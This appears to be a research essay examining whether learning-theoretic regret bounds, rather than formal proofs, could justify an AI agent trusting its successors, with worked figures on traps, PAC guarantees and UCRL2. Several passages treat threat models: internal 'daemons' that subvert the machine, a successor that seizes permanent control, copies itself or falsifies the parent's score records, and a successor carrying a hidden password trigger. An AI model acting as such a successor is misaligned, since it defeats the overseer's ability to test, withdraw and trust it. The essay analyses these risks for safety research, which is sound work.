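Shared goals aren't enough for a good result. Suppose version 1 earns 0.6 a step and version 2 could earn 0.9, but version 2 would hand control straight back if it ever received it. Version 1 then has no reason to hand over, and as long as it keeps control, version 2's plan doesn't affect the total. Neither can raise the total by changing its own plan alone, though they could earn 0.3 more a step if both changed. A regret bound for the game would have to rule out stalemates like this.

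Kosoy finally observes that the initial algorithm may already have a regret bound close to the best possible. Self-improvement might then consist mainly of fitting the algorithm to its hardware, up to the limit set by the best implementation. If so, many modifications would leave the guarantee intact. Regret depends only on the actions an agent chooses, so a rewrite that chooses the same actions faster has the same regret at each step. A learner can therefore adopt a faster sorting routine and keep its regret bound, provided that somebody has checked that the new routine gives the same results, whereas an agent that relies on descending trust loses a level of its theory even for that change.

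### Does the Löbian obstacle still arise?

The reconstructed argument that it doesn't arise has four steps.

1. The designers choose a learning algorithm $A$ and a hypothesis class $H$.
2. They prove, in ordinary mathematics, that the regret of $A$ is at most $R(T)$ in every environment in $H$.
3. They give reasons to think that the real environment is in $H$ and that the reward measures what they value.
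4. They switch $A$ on, and it acts on what it learns from experience.

$A$ never has to prove that its own conclusions, or a successor's, are true, which is the step where the proof-based parent got stuck. $A$ can try a child that reasons in PA, in a stronger theory or in no formal theory, and keep it if the results are good. As with any theorem, the designers rely on the soundness of their mathematics when they accept this one, but they don't have to prove that soundness within the same mathematics.

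I find this convincing as far as it goes. In the chocolate problem too, designers could show that a line of successors was safe when the first program couldn't. But unlike that program, a learner can act even though it can't certify itself.

A learner could use a regret theorem to justify trusting a successor. If PA proves that every agent running $A$ has regret at most $R(T)$ in $H$, then a parent that reasons in PA can find this proof and accept its conclusion without foreseeing any of the child's actions. The same is true if the child runs a better algorithm with its own provable bound. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the parent has proved the statement it relies on. The theorem does apply if the child acts on proofs in PA and its regret bound depends on everything PA proves being true.

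In a forum discussion of the obstacle, one participant thought it was legitimate to respond by not building agents on logic, but that this left the puzzle of why reinforcement learning should manage what logic can't. A regret bound doesn't explain why. It also doesn't provide a formal account of how an agent could reason that its decisions are good because its beliefs are true, though it makes such an account unnecessary for getting the agent to act.

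Self-reference also causes trouble in the hypothesis class, since a learner can't exactly model a world that contains it, let alone one that also contains a smarter successor. Kosoy calls this problem *irreflexivity*, and she expects her theory to allow for self-modification only after solving it. Her proposed remedy is the *incomplete model*, which describes some regularities of the environment and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a set $\Phi$ of environments, and the agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

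$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

An incomplete model of a successor might specify only that the successor earns at least 0.8 per round on a certain kind of task, so the parent wouldn't have to model how the successor does this. A parent has to base its approval on general properties like this one, and here it would learn the property instead of proving it.

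### Where the proof has gone

With a regret bound, the designers still need a proof, but it is about the learning algorithm and doesn't certify each approval of a successor. Part of Yudkowsky's case for proof still applies, because the designers still take the risk of a false axiom only once.

The theorem also applies only while the machine runs $A$. Kosoy considers malign agents, which she calls daemons, that might arise inside an AI's reasoning. She argues that the regret bound covers a daemon that works through the AI's normal outputs, because it affects the reward. But the bound no longer applies if a daemon breaks the software from inside or uses physical side effects of the computation, because the designers' model of the machine is then false.

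She proposes homomorphic encryption against daemons of this second sort. It lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it would slow the AI down greatly. Her alternative is extremely careful formal verification of the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings. So a regret-based design might still need proofs about a computer chip, which is where Yudkowsky thought proof would work best.

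Some researchers on the other side have also moved towards guarantees for whole systems. One, who still works on tiling, has lost interest in the Löbian approach and would rather prove safety properties of the overall system than a safety statement for every action, though those properties would still have to tile. In Kosoy's approach, the simplest way to preserve the guarantee is to keep $A$ fixed while the agent's knowledge and successors change. Most learning theory makes a similar assumption. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees fix the hypothesis class, the update rule or the computational model in advance.

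### Ten candidate successors

Suppose a parent has ten candidate successors and 10,000 rounds of work. In each round it puts one candidate in charge, sees a score between 0 and 1, and then takes back control. Each candidate has a fixed average score, which the parent doesn't know, and a trial has no effect on later rounds. This is the slot-machine problem with ten machines. For $K$ machines and $T$ rounds, good algorithms have worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Leaving constants aside,

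$$\sqrt{10\times 10{,}000}\approx 316.$$

The parent loses about 316 units compared with running the best candidate every time, or about 3% of the maximum score per round.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. After $n$ trials, a candidate's observed average is uncertain by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the parent divides its rounds equally, each candidate gets 1,000 trials, and the uncertainty is about 0.032. The parent can't reliably distinguish candidates whose true averages differ by less than that. It may therefore lose up to about 0.032 a round, or about 316 over 10,000 rounds.

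The parent loses less in total on a much worse candidate than on a slightly worse one, because it notices the difference sooner. If a candidate's average is $\Delta$ below the best, the parent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ trials to notice and loses $\Delta$ on each, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. It loses about 20 units on a candidate that is worse by 0.05 and about 2 on one that is worse by 0.5. A saboteur that scores zero every time therefore causes one of the smallest total losses.

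The parent achieves this without reading any candidate's code or proving anything about it. A candidate may be far more intelligent than the parent, as long as the parent can see the scores. But the bound grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and the same 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 3,162 units, or 32% of a unit per round. With a million, it gives 100,000 units, which is more than the parent could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. A parent that chooses among all the programs it could write would need some structure that lets it learn about some programs by trying others.

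### When the parent can't withdraw a successor

Suppose one of the ten candidates never gives back control once it has it, and scores zero from then on, while the best candidate averages 0.9. The parent tries each candidate in turn and reaches this one in round 10. Compared with using the best candidate, the parent loses an average of 0.9 in each of the remaining 9,991 rounds, or nearly 9,000 units in all.

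The argument fails at the step that limits the number of bad rounds. Regret is still the sum, over the candidates, of the rounds each one runs multiplied by its shortfall. In the original example, the parent could keep that sum small by dropping a candidate once the evidence was clear enough. Here a single trial provides enough evidence, but the parent can no longer act on it, so it loses almost everything to the saboteur instead of a unit or two.

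The parent also loses if it refuses to try any candidate. If it could earn 0.5 a round by doing the work itself, it would still earn 0.4 a round less than the best candidate would, a loss of 4,000 units over 10,000 rounds. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as does the loss from trying a bad candidate. If the candidates look alike before the trial, the parent needs another source of information, which in Kosoy's proposal is the adviser.

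A successor can affect later rounds even after the parent switches it off, because it may have copied itself to another machine or altered the records from which the parent reads the scores. The original bound applies only if later rounds go as if the trial had never happened. If the parent can repair the damage within a fixed time, the regret can stay sublinear, but with a larger bound. Kosoy notes that most known bounds require a learning time many times longer than the environment takes to reset or settle down. She finds this unsatisfactory because a learner with a good model should be able to predict some consequences without waiting to see them.

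### Can performance criteria do without logic?

Kosoy and Demski also discussed what an agent can work out before it acts, in a 2019 debate about the role of logic. Demski compared logic to prediction. An agent ultimately wants reward, but it learns a great deal by predicting its observations, and Demski argued that reasoning about computations and imaginary situations helps in a similar way. For example, an agent that has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking, before it has played many real games. Demski worried that learning theory describes agents that never get anything right on the first try. This matters for an agent about to approve a successor that it can't withdraw, because it gets only one try.

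Kosoy replied that there are no "learning-theoretic agents", only agents with good learning-theoretic properties. If learning theory proves a property impossible, no agent has it, even one that uses logic. She would rather specify how well an agent should perform than how it should think. A regret bound refers only to reward, but prediction turns out to be useful for meeting it. The algorithms she uses to prove such bounds make predictions. They use posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. She was not convinced that logic has a similar connection with reward, but said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

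Demski thought that Kosoy was asking a different question. Kosoy seemed to start from a fairly fixed idea of regret and look for ways to achieve it, while Demski was looking for a notion of regret that captured what intelligent reasoners do. Demski found that defining some of these notions required logic from the start, much as defining Bayesian regret requires a prior. Kosoy answered that she, too, keeps refining the criterion.

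They also disagreed about programs that read each other's source code. Critch's programs cooperate by searching for proofs. Kosoy thought such models were poorly motivated and proposed studying a population of learners that meet in pairs for single games, see each other's code and learn from experience how to reason about it. She also described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programs simulate each other until a random stopping time. One possible program starts with "cooperate" and then copies the other's answer. If the programs are likely to run for long enough, two copies of it cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem, and neither player gains by switching to another program.

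To account for learning by thinking, Kosoy sketched *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can run programs on an attached computer. Suppose a short but slow program describes part of the environment, and a long but fast program gives the same outputs. The agent can learn the short program from few observations, but that program runs too slowly to guide decisions. The agent would need far more observations to learn the long program from observations alone. But in its free time, it can run computations until it learns that the two programs agree, then use the fast one. A regret bound for such an agent could count physical observations and computations separately.

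Kosoy called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details, although her later proposal for recursive metalearning also gives the agent beliefs about what programs compute. I think she is right that a criterion should concern what an agent achieves, but this doesn't answer Demski's point. An ordinary regret bound allows a period of trial and error in which the agent does badly, and Demski wanted a criterion that an agent could fail by acting before thinking.

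## What does a regret bound say about a single action?

A regret bound limits total regret, and very different runs can have the same total. Suppose a hospital lets a learning algorithm choose treatments for 10,000 patients. The worst treatment scores 0 and the best scores 1, and a theorem caps the algorithm's regret at 100. The algorithm might give every patient a treatment that scores 0.99, or it might give 9,900 patients the best treatment and 100 patients the worst. The regret is 100 either way. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) also use drug treatment as an example in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, where they point out that a regret bound can't distinguish many minor side effects from a few severe complications.

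A proof that a treatment is safe covers the patient about to receive it, but the regret bound of 100 doesn't protect that patient, because one patient can add at most 1 to the total. In general, if the harm from an action ends with that action, a bound above 1 doesn't rule out any single action at any step.

The number of bad actions may also have no limit, since most regret bounds grow with the horizon. Suppose an algorithm makes the worst choice in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best choice in every other round. Its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$, which is a strong bound, but it makes the worst choice 1,000 times in the first million rounds and never stops making it. Dann and colleagues use a similar construction to show that an algorithm can satisfy any regret bound that keeps growing and still make infinitely many mistakes.

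### Averages, probabilities and counts

Their paper concerns *episodic* learning, in which the agent plays a series of episodes of fixed length and the environment resets after each one. The *gap* $\Delta_k$ is the expected reward that the agent loses in episode $k$ by using its current policy instead of the best one. The sum of the gaps over a run is the regret of that run, which depends on luck because luck affects what the agent learns. Theorists prove several kinds of theorem about the gaps, including PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds.

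| Guarantee | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|
| Expected regret | Averaged over all possible runs, the sum of the gaps is at most $R(T)$ |
| High-probability regret | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of the gaps is at most $R(T,\delta)$ |
| PAC | With probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $F(\varepsilon,\delta)$ episodes have a gap above $\varepsilon$ |
| Uniform-PAC | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the PAC limit holds for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ at once |

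Kosoy defines regret as an expectation, so her bounds are of the first kind. An expected regret of 1,000 could mean that every run loses about 1,000, or that one run in a thousand loses a million and the others lose nothing. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that when a slot-machine algorithm has the best possible expected regret, its regret necessarily has a very heavy tail, that of a truncated Cauchy distribution. With a tail like this, a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. The most likely cause of a large loss is that the best machine pays badly in its first few trials and the algorithm gives up on it.

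A high-probability bound limits the loss in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs and does not limit it in the rest. An algorithm that uses a bad policy forever with probability $\delta$, and the best policy otherwise, satisfies the bound even though its expected regret is linear. However, $\delta$ can often be made very small without loosening the bound much, because these bounds typically depend on $\ln(1/\delta)$, which only triples when $\delta$ falls from 1% to one in a million.

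PAC bounds limit the number of mistakes rather than their total size. A theorem might allow at most 1,000 episodes with a gap above 0.1. Those episodes could come at any time and be as bad as possible, and the agent could have a gap of 0.05 in all the others forever. Many PAC algorithms do keep a small gap forever, because they stop learning once their policy is good enough.

Some authors use PAC to mean a guarantee about the policy an algorithm outputs at the end of training. Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys such results and recommends them where mistakes are harmful, as in a clinical trial. Such guarantees would suit a parent that tests candidate successors in a simulation and then installs one, since mistakes in the simulation do no harm. The parent would still have to know that the simulation resembles the world closely enough.

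With high probability, a uniform-PAC algorithm's policy converges to the best one, and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. But no algorithm can combine even an ordinary PAC bound at a small enough tolerance with sublinear expected regret at every horizon. Suppose the left of two slot machines is better, and there is some chance that a player tries the right one only a few times before abandoning it. If the right machine were improved enough to become the better one, a few pulls couldn't reliably reveal the change, so the player might abandon it again and lose reward on every later pull. To keep expected regret sublinear at every horizon, the player has to keep going back to the machine that looks worse, just as a parent would have to keep retrying successors it had rejected. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this conflict because it is given the discount factor in advance and adjusts its exploration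 to match.

### Limits on each round

Even a uniform-PAC algorithm can use a terrible policy in some very late round. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger requirement: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in every round $t$ is below a limit that shrinks as $t$ grows. The limit can't shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Algorithms that permanently discard an option once the evidence against it is strong enough can reach this rate. Optimistic algorithms, which rate each option as highly as the evidence allows, can't reach it, although some have nearly optimal uniform-PAC bounds.

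With $K$ options, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{K/t}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a parent with ten candidate successors, the limit is about 0.03 in round 10,000, so the parent could be confident that its current choice was nearly the best. In round 5 the limit is 1.4, which is more than the parent could lose in one round, so it gives no protection in the early rounds, when the parent tries each candidate for the first time.

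*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces algorithms that output a number $\varepsilon_k$, called a *policy certificate*, before each episode $k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\varepsilon_k$ in every episode. An algorithm could meet this requirement by always outputting the largest possible gap, so the definition also limits either the sum of the certificates or the number of large ones. If the algorithm is treating patients, for example, a doctor can take over when the certificate for a patient is too large.

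An optimistic algorithm computes a certificate from the set of models still consistent with its data. It uses this set to derive an upper limit on the best policy's expected reward and a lower limit on its current policy's expected reward, and the certificate is the difference between the two. The guarantee concerns expected reward, so a patient may still have a bad outcome under a policy with a small certificate.

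This comes closest to a per-action guarantee, and a parent could refuse to run any successor whose certificate was too large. But a large certificate will stay large if the successor would take over permanently and the parent can learn more about it only by installing it.

### Episodes and unbroken runs

All these episodic results assume that the world resets after each episode, as in a flight simulator. Under that assumption, a pilot that crashes 1,000 times in a million flights can have an excellent regret bound.

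Kosoy points out that some theorists use episodes even when the world doesn't reset. They compare the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode alone, taking everything the agent did earlier as given. If an agent destroys its only aeroplane on the third flight, it has some regret for that flight but none for any later one, because no policy could make the plane fly again. Similarly, a parent that hands permanent control to a bad successor in the third episode would have no regret in later episodes, because nothing it could do then would make any difference. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear episodic regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

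In one unbroken run, regret is measured against an agent that acted well from the first step. If a pilot loses the aeroplane, that agent still has one, so the pilot's regret keeps growing until the run ends. A sublinear bound for an unbroken run therefore limits the chance of entering a trap, whereas an episodic bound doesn't. Whether such a bound exists when there are traps is a separate question.

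### How likely can a trap be?

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent enters a trap in the first half of a run of $T$ steps. Suppose the trap lowers the best expected reward the agent can still achieve by at least $c$ for each remaining step. At least $T/2$ steps remain, so entering the trap lowers the best achievable expected total reward by at least $cT/2$.

Good decisions elsewhere can't cancel this cost. Each action either preserves the best expected total still within reach or lowers it, and the regret is the expected sum of these losses. (Kosoy proves this for discounted rewards, and the same argument works for a finite horizon.) No loss is negative, so the trap alone gives

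$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ge p\cdot\frac{cT}{2}.$$

If a theorem caps the regret at $R(T)$, it follows that

$$p\le\frac{2R(T)}{cT}.$$

Take $R(T)=10\sqrt{T}$ and $c=1$, the largest possible cost when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit is then $20/\sqrt{T}$.

| Steps in the run | Highest possible chance of a trap in the first half |
|---|---|
| 400 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 million | 2% |
| 100 million | 0.2% |
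| $4\times10^{14}$ | one in a million |

Each tenfold reduction in risk requires a run 100 times as long. At one action per second, the run in the last row would take about 13 million years.

The 2% bound covers the first 500,000 steps of the million-step run combined, so it doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of self-modifications, unlike the error rate in Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating mistakes. It also limits the risk of each action, since no step can carry more risk than the total. The average risk per step is at most 4 in 100 million, but the bound doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If the agent has only one opportunity to install a successor, the whole 2% could fall on that decision.

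The bound gives less protection against traps near the end of the run. If $m$ steps remain when the agent enters a trap, the trap adds only $cm$ to the regret, and the limit on $p$ becomes $R(T)/(cm)$. In the million-step run, $R(T)$ is 10,000, so the bound allows an agent to enter a trap with certainty when 10,000 steps remain. The trap would still harm people who are there after the run ends, but the regret doesn't include that harm. A longer horizon only delays this unprotected period, but the designers can avoid the problem by adding a final reward based on the state in which the agent leaves the world.

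The step counts in the table are large because the theorem limits only the average regret. Suppose a high-probability theorem capped the regret of a run at $10\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}$, again with $c=1$. Once this cap is below $T/2$, entering a trap in the first half of the run would push the regret above it, so the chance of doing so is at most $\delta$. For $\delta$ equal to one in a million, the cap would fall below $T/2$ after about 5,500 steps. But theorems get this weak dependence on $\delta$ from many repeated observations, which an agent can't collect by entering a trap.

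### The price of a catastrophe

The derivation also requires rewards to have an upper and a lower limit. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* warns that unlimited losses lead to problems like the St. Petersburg paradox, in which rare but enormous payoffs make an expected value infinite. A loss with a tiny probability could then outweigh everything else the agent might learn.

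Within those limits, the reward also has to reflect how bad a catastrophe is. The chemical plant's reward doesn't, because it depends only on whether a day had an accident. A small leak lowers the reward by 1, and so does an explosion that kills the night shift, if the plant is running again the next day. The explosion isn't even a trap by the formal definition, because the agent can go on collecting rewards. If an irreversible harm lowers the reward by only 0.01 per step, the upper limit on $p$ for a million steps is 200%, which rules out no possible value of $p$.

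Scoring the catastrophe at its full severity creates a different problem. Suppose it is a million times worse per step than an ordinary mistake. If losses range from 0 to 1, an ordinary mistake then has a loss of at most one millionth. With $R(T)=10\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per step doesn't fall below one millionth until the run exceeds $10^{14}$ steps, so until then the bound would allow the agent to make ordinary mistakes at every step. A single bound can't easily cover both harm and everyday performance, but designers could prove a separate bound for each.

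### Proofs also depend on a model

All these limits assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and low regret within the class doesn't guarantee sensible actions outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the class contains only slot machines. Each pull shows a 0 or a 1, and each wrong action adds 1 to the regret. A policy takes the wrong action as long as the results alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the right action when the pattern first breaks. On any slot machine with independent results, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy takes fewer than three wrong actions on average. In a world where the results really do alternate, it takes the wrong action forever. Fan and Glynn find that even a small error in the model can make regret grow much faster than the usual theory predicts, although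 they can modify the algorithms to make them more robust.

A defender of regret bounds can reply that proofs have the same weakness, since they depend on the agent's axioms and its description of the world. Kosoy says she is aiming for a quantitative theory of risk that would eventually estimate the probability that a system is misaligned. She expects wide margins of error, since some of the numbers would have to come from studying people, physics and weaker AI systems. On this view, regret bounds and proofs are both ways to estimate risk, and neither offers certainty.

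Let $q$ be the chance that a method's assumptions are false. The risk is at most $q$ with a valid proof of safety and at most $q+p$ with a regret bound, where $p$ is the trap limit. If $q$ is 1% for both, a trap limit of 2% triples the maximum risk, while a limit of one in a million makes almost no difference. The regret bound could even give a lower maximum than the proof, because a hypothesis class can contain many possible worlds, whereas a proof may need a more specific description of one. If $q$ is 5% for the proof and 1% for the class, a 2% trap limit gives a maximum risk of 3% with the regret bound, compared with 5% with the proof. But the designers can't enlarge the class freely if it contains traps, because the regret bound must hold throughout it.

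This reply works well for designers deciding whether to switch on the whole system, because they need to know the total risk. It helps the agent much less in deciding about a particular successor, because the regret theorem gives the same bound for every candidate, including one the agent already has good reason to suspect.

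## How long does it take before the guarantee means anything?

An agent approves a successor after finitely many steps, using a finite computer. Many theorems about learning describe only what happens as some quantity grows without bound. Their value to the agent depends on which quantity that is and how large it has to be.

### Three limits

A guarantee is *asymptotic* if it holds only in a limit. In much of the literature, the limit is in elapsed time. One fixed agent runs forever, and its actions eventually become as good as the best policy's. Such a guarantee can mean very little when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.999$, everything after step 10,000 carries only 0.005% of the total weight. An agent could earn nothing for 10,000 steps, then act perfectly forever, and satisfy the theorem despite losing nearly all the value it could have earned.

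Kosoy rejects limits in elapsed time for this reason and takes the limit in the discount factor instead. Her test requires regret, measured over the agent's whole life, to tend to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent that always wastes its first $10/(1-\gamma)$ steps, ten times its horizon, eventually acts perfectly at every $\gamma$ but fails the test. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps whatever its horizon passes, because its loss shrinks as the horizon grows, to only 0.1% at a horizon of 10 million steps.

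A guarantee can also hold only in the limit of computing power, with the agent's beliefs becoming reliable as it computes for longer. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, have guarantees of this kind. These guarantees may not specify how much computation is enough, and the agent may have to act long before it has done that much.

Even Kosoy's limit leaves open how long the horizon has to be. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a theorem that if every finite subset of a countable hypothesis class is learnable, so is the whole class. A learner can achieve this by considering only the first few hypotheses on its list when the horizon is short, and more as the horizon grows. If the true environment is the billionth on the list, the learner may ignore it at every horizon anyone cares about. Kosoy compares studying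 this limit to the study of algorithms, where people usually work out how running time grows before considering inputs of a particular size.

### Setting the horizon in advance

Kosoy's definition of learnability allows a different policy for each discount factor, so the designers have to decide how far ahead the agent should look before they switch it on. To see why this can be unavoidable, suppose an agent can install one permanent successor. It earns nothing while it works on the design, and after $n$ steps of work the successor will earn $1-1/n$ per step. Over $T$ steps the total is

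$$(T-n)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is largest at $n=\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 steps, the agent should design for 100 steps, and it earns 9,801. If it follows the same plan when it has a million steps, it earns about 989,900, whereas 1,000 steps of design would have earned about 998,000. For any fixed $n$, the regret per step tends to $1/n$, and an agent that never stops designing earns nothing at all. No single policy has sublinear regret here, although the agent knows the environment perfectly.

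The difficulty arises because the installation is permanent. An agent that can always return to any state can correct an early choice, and some algorithms for such environments don't need to know the horizon.

### A bound with its constants

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a bound with explicit constants for one of these algorithms, UCRL2. The bound applies to MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions in each state and a finite *diameter* $D$. The diameter is the longest expected time to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. A finite diameter rules out traps, since the agent can always get back.

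UCRL2 repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the reward and the next-state probabilities for every action in every state, with a margin of error for each estimate.
2. Among all the MDPs that fit within these margins, it picks the one that offers the highest average reward, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
3. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then recalculates.

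If the optimistic choice is correct, the agent earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the agent collects data that narrow the margins. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

for every starting state and every $T>1$. The algorithm needs only $S$, $A$ and $\delta$ as inputs.

In a small environment with 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, with $\delta=0.05$, the bound on regret over $T$ steps doesn't fall below $T$ until $T$ reaches about 5.9 billion. Before that point it guarantees nothing, because no agent can lose more than $T$ in $T$ steps.

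Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound on expected regret that grows only with $\ln T$. Its main term is $34^2D^2S^2A\ln(T)/g$, where $g$ is the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies. The last column of the table uses this term with $g=0.1$ and omits a term that doesn't grow with $T$.

| Average loss per step that the bound allows | Steps needed, square-root bound | Time at one step per second | Steps needed, logarithmic bound |
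|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 5.9 billion | 187 years | 57 billion |
| 0.1 | 700 billion | 22,000 years | 630 billion |
| 0.01 | 81 trillion | 2.6 million years | 6.8 trillion |

The logarithmic bound grows more slowly but takes almost ten times as long to become informative. Some earlier logarithmic bounds were worse because, as Jaksch and colleagues point out, they held only asymptotically and hid an additional term exponential in the number of states. In the long run, no consistently good algorithm can have regret below a certain multiple of $\ln T$. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) proves that this multiple is at most $16\,SA\,D^3$ divided by the square of the gap, or 160 million in the example, but this result doesn't show how long it takes before the multiple applies.

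Ignoring the logarithm, the number of steps the square-root bound requires is proportional to $D^2S^2A$ and inversely proportional to the square of the acceptable loss. Doubling the number of states quadruples the number of steps. The number also grows with $D$ because an agent that explores a bad region may need up to $D$ steps on average to get out. With ten candidate successors, a few thousand rounds were enough because the parent could always withdraw them, so there was effectively one state and the parent never had to find a way back.

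This guarantee assumes an environment that never changes. Jaksch and colleagues also give one for environments whose rules change a known number of times, with a regret bound proportional to $T^{2/3}$. In the example, a single change raises the number of steps before the bound becomes informative from 5.9 billion to about 12 quadrillion. A successor that alters how its surroundings work could cause such a change.

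### How much of the delay is real?

None of these figures shows that UCRL2 really needs billions of steps to learn a 20-state environment. They show how long it takes before this particular theorem rules out total failure. To find out how much of the delay is unavoidable, one needs a lower bound, and Jaksch and colleagues prove one. For any algorithm there is an MDP of the given size in which the expected regret is at least

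$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT},$$

provided that there are at least 10 states and 10 actions, the diameter is not too small and $T\ge DSA$. With 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30, the lower bound applies from step 6,000, where it guarantees a loss of 90 units, or 1.5% of the maximum. The upper bound for the same environment is empty until about 119 billion steps. The worst case could lie almost anywhere between them.

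*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrowed the range by using margins of error that account for how much the observed outcomes vary. Its regret bound is of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. A bound from 2018 had $D$ outside the square root. If constants and logarithms stayed the same, the new bound would cut the 5.9 billion steps by a factor of $DS/\Gamma$. That factor is 10 if any state can follow any other, which would leave about 590 million steps, and 100 if only two states can follow each action, which would leave about 59 million.

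The diameter can also exaggerate the difficulty, for example when an environment has a remote corner that takes a million steps to reach and offers nothing of value. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with the *bias span*, which is roughly how much more total reward an optimal agent can expect from the best starting state than from the worst. The remote corner then matters only to the extent that starting there would reduce the agent's total reward. According to Jaksch and colleagues, however, the algorithm needs an upper limit on the bias span in advance, and without one its bound grows faster with the number of states.

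Without such knowledge, a learner may have to run for an impractically long time before the faster, logarithmic kind of guarantee means anything. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example where the agent can earn an average of 1/2 per step or try an action that may lead to a region where it earns 1. Each try succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, which may be zero, making the better region unreachable. To have logarithmic regret when $\varepsilon=0$, the agent can make only about $\ln T$ tries in $T$ steps. But if $\varepsilon$ is actually 0.01, it needs about 100 tries, and at that rate it makes the hundredth around step $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. An agent that tries often enough to find the better region in reasonable time therefore can't have logarithmic regret if that region is unreachable.

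Even the improved bounds become informative too late to help an agent that is about to install its first successor. Any limit on the chance of a trap would be uninformative for just as long if it were derived from a bound of this size. A proof, if the agent could find one, would cover that first decision.

### The password game

The number of states is a poor measure of how hard the real world is to learn. Kosoy notes that $n$ objects with $m$ possible conditions each have $m^n$ joint states, so ten objects with ten conditions have 10 billion. Put into the UCRL2 bound, that many states would require more than $10^{27}$ steps. Yet a short program may describe how all the objects behave. One might therefore hope for a bound that grows with the length $K$ of the shortest description of the environment:

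$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le C\,K^{\alpha}D^{\beta}T^{\rho},\qquad \rho<1,$$

with fixed exponents and $C$ standing for constants and logarithms. For slot machines a comparable result exists, in which regret grows with the square root of the information the agent has to learn.

Kosoy's *password game* shows that no such bound can hold in general, even without traps. The agent sits at a terminal and enters a password one binary digit at a time. If it enters all $n$ digits correctly, it reaches a state where it can stay and earn 1 at every step. If it gets any digit wrong, it learns only that the whole password was wrong and has to start again. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

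The rules take a fixed number of bits to describe and the password takes $n$, so $K$ is about $n$. If the agent knows the password, it can get from any state to any other in at most about $2n$ steps. But if all passwords are equally likely, no algorithm can find the right one faster than by trying them one after another. This takes about 10 million steps on average for a 20-bit password, and about $3\times10^{19}$ for a 60-bit one.

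In $T = 2^n/4$ steps, the agent can test at most a fraction $1/(4n)$ of the passwords, so it almost certainly earns nothing, while an agent that knew the password would earn nearly 1 per step. The regret is therefore close to $T$, which is exponential in $n$. The bound would require $T^{1-\rho}$ to be no larger than a polynomial in $n$, which is false once $n$ is large enough. UCRL2's bound still holds because it grows with the number of states, and the game has about $2^n$ of them.

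A successor might contain a password of its own, behaving well except when it receives one particular 60-bit input. A parent that only observes its scores would need around $10^{18}$ trials to find that input, but a parent that can analyse the code might find it immediately. This is an advantage of the proof-based approach, provided the condition isn't too well hidden in the code.

### Epistemic regret

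Kosoy responds by changing what regret measures. Ordinary regret compares the agent with one that knows the environment completely, including the password. But the password is random, so intelligence doesn't help an agent guess it. She proposes counting an agent's ignorance as a failure only when it concerns structure in the environment that the agent could learn, not when it concerns what is merely random. She calls this measure *epistemic regret*.

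In a game of a million steps with a 20-bit password, the agent can test 50,000 of about a million possible passwords, and its expected reward is about 24,000. If each password counts as a separate hypothesis, regret compares the agent with a player who knows the right password, and it is about 976,000. If the game counts as a single hypothesis with a random password, regret compares the agent with a player who knows only the rules and also has to guess, so it is zero even though the agent's expected reward is the same.

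To draw the line between structure and chance, Kosoy uses *sophistication*, a concept from algorithmic statistics. Consider all the ways to split a nearly shortest description of the environment into a program and the data it runs on. The sophistication $P$ is the length of the shortest program in any such split, and the remaining $K-P$ bits are random. Leaving out a small correction, she hopes for a bound of the form

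$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le C\,P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta(K-P)}\,D^{\beta}\,T^{\rho},$$

with $\eta$ another constant. An environment with 1,000 bits of structure and 10 bits of chance would then cost a polynomial in 1,000 and an exponential only in 10.

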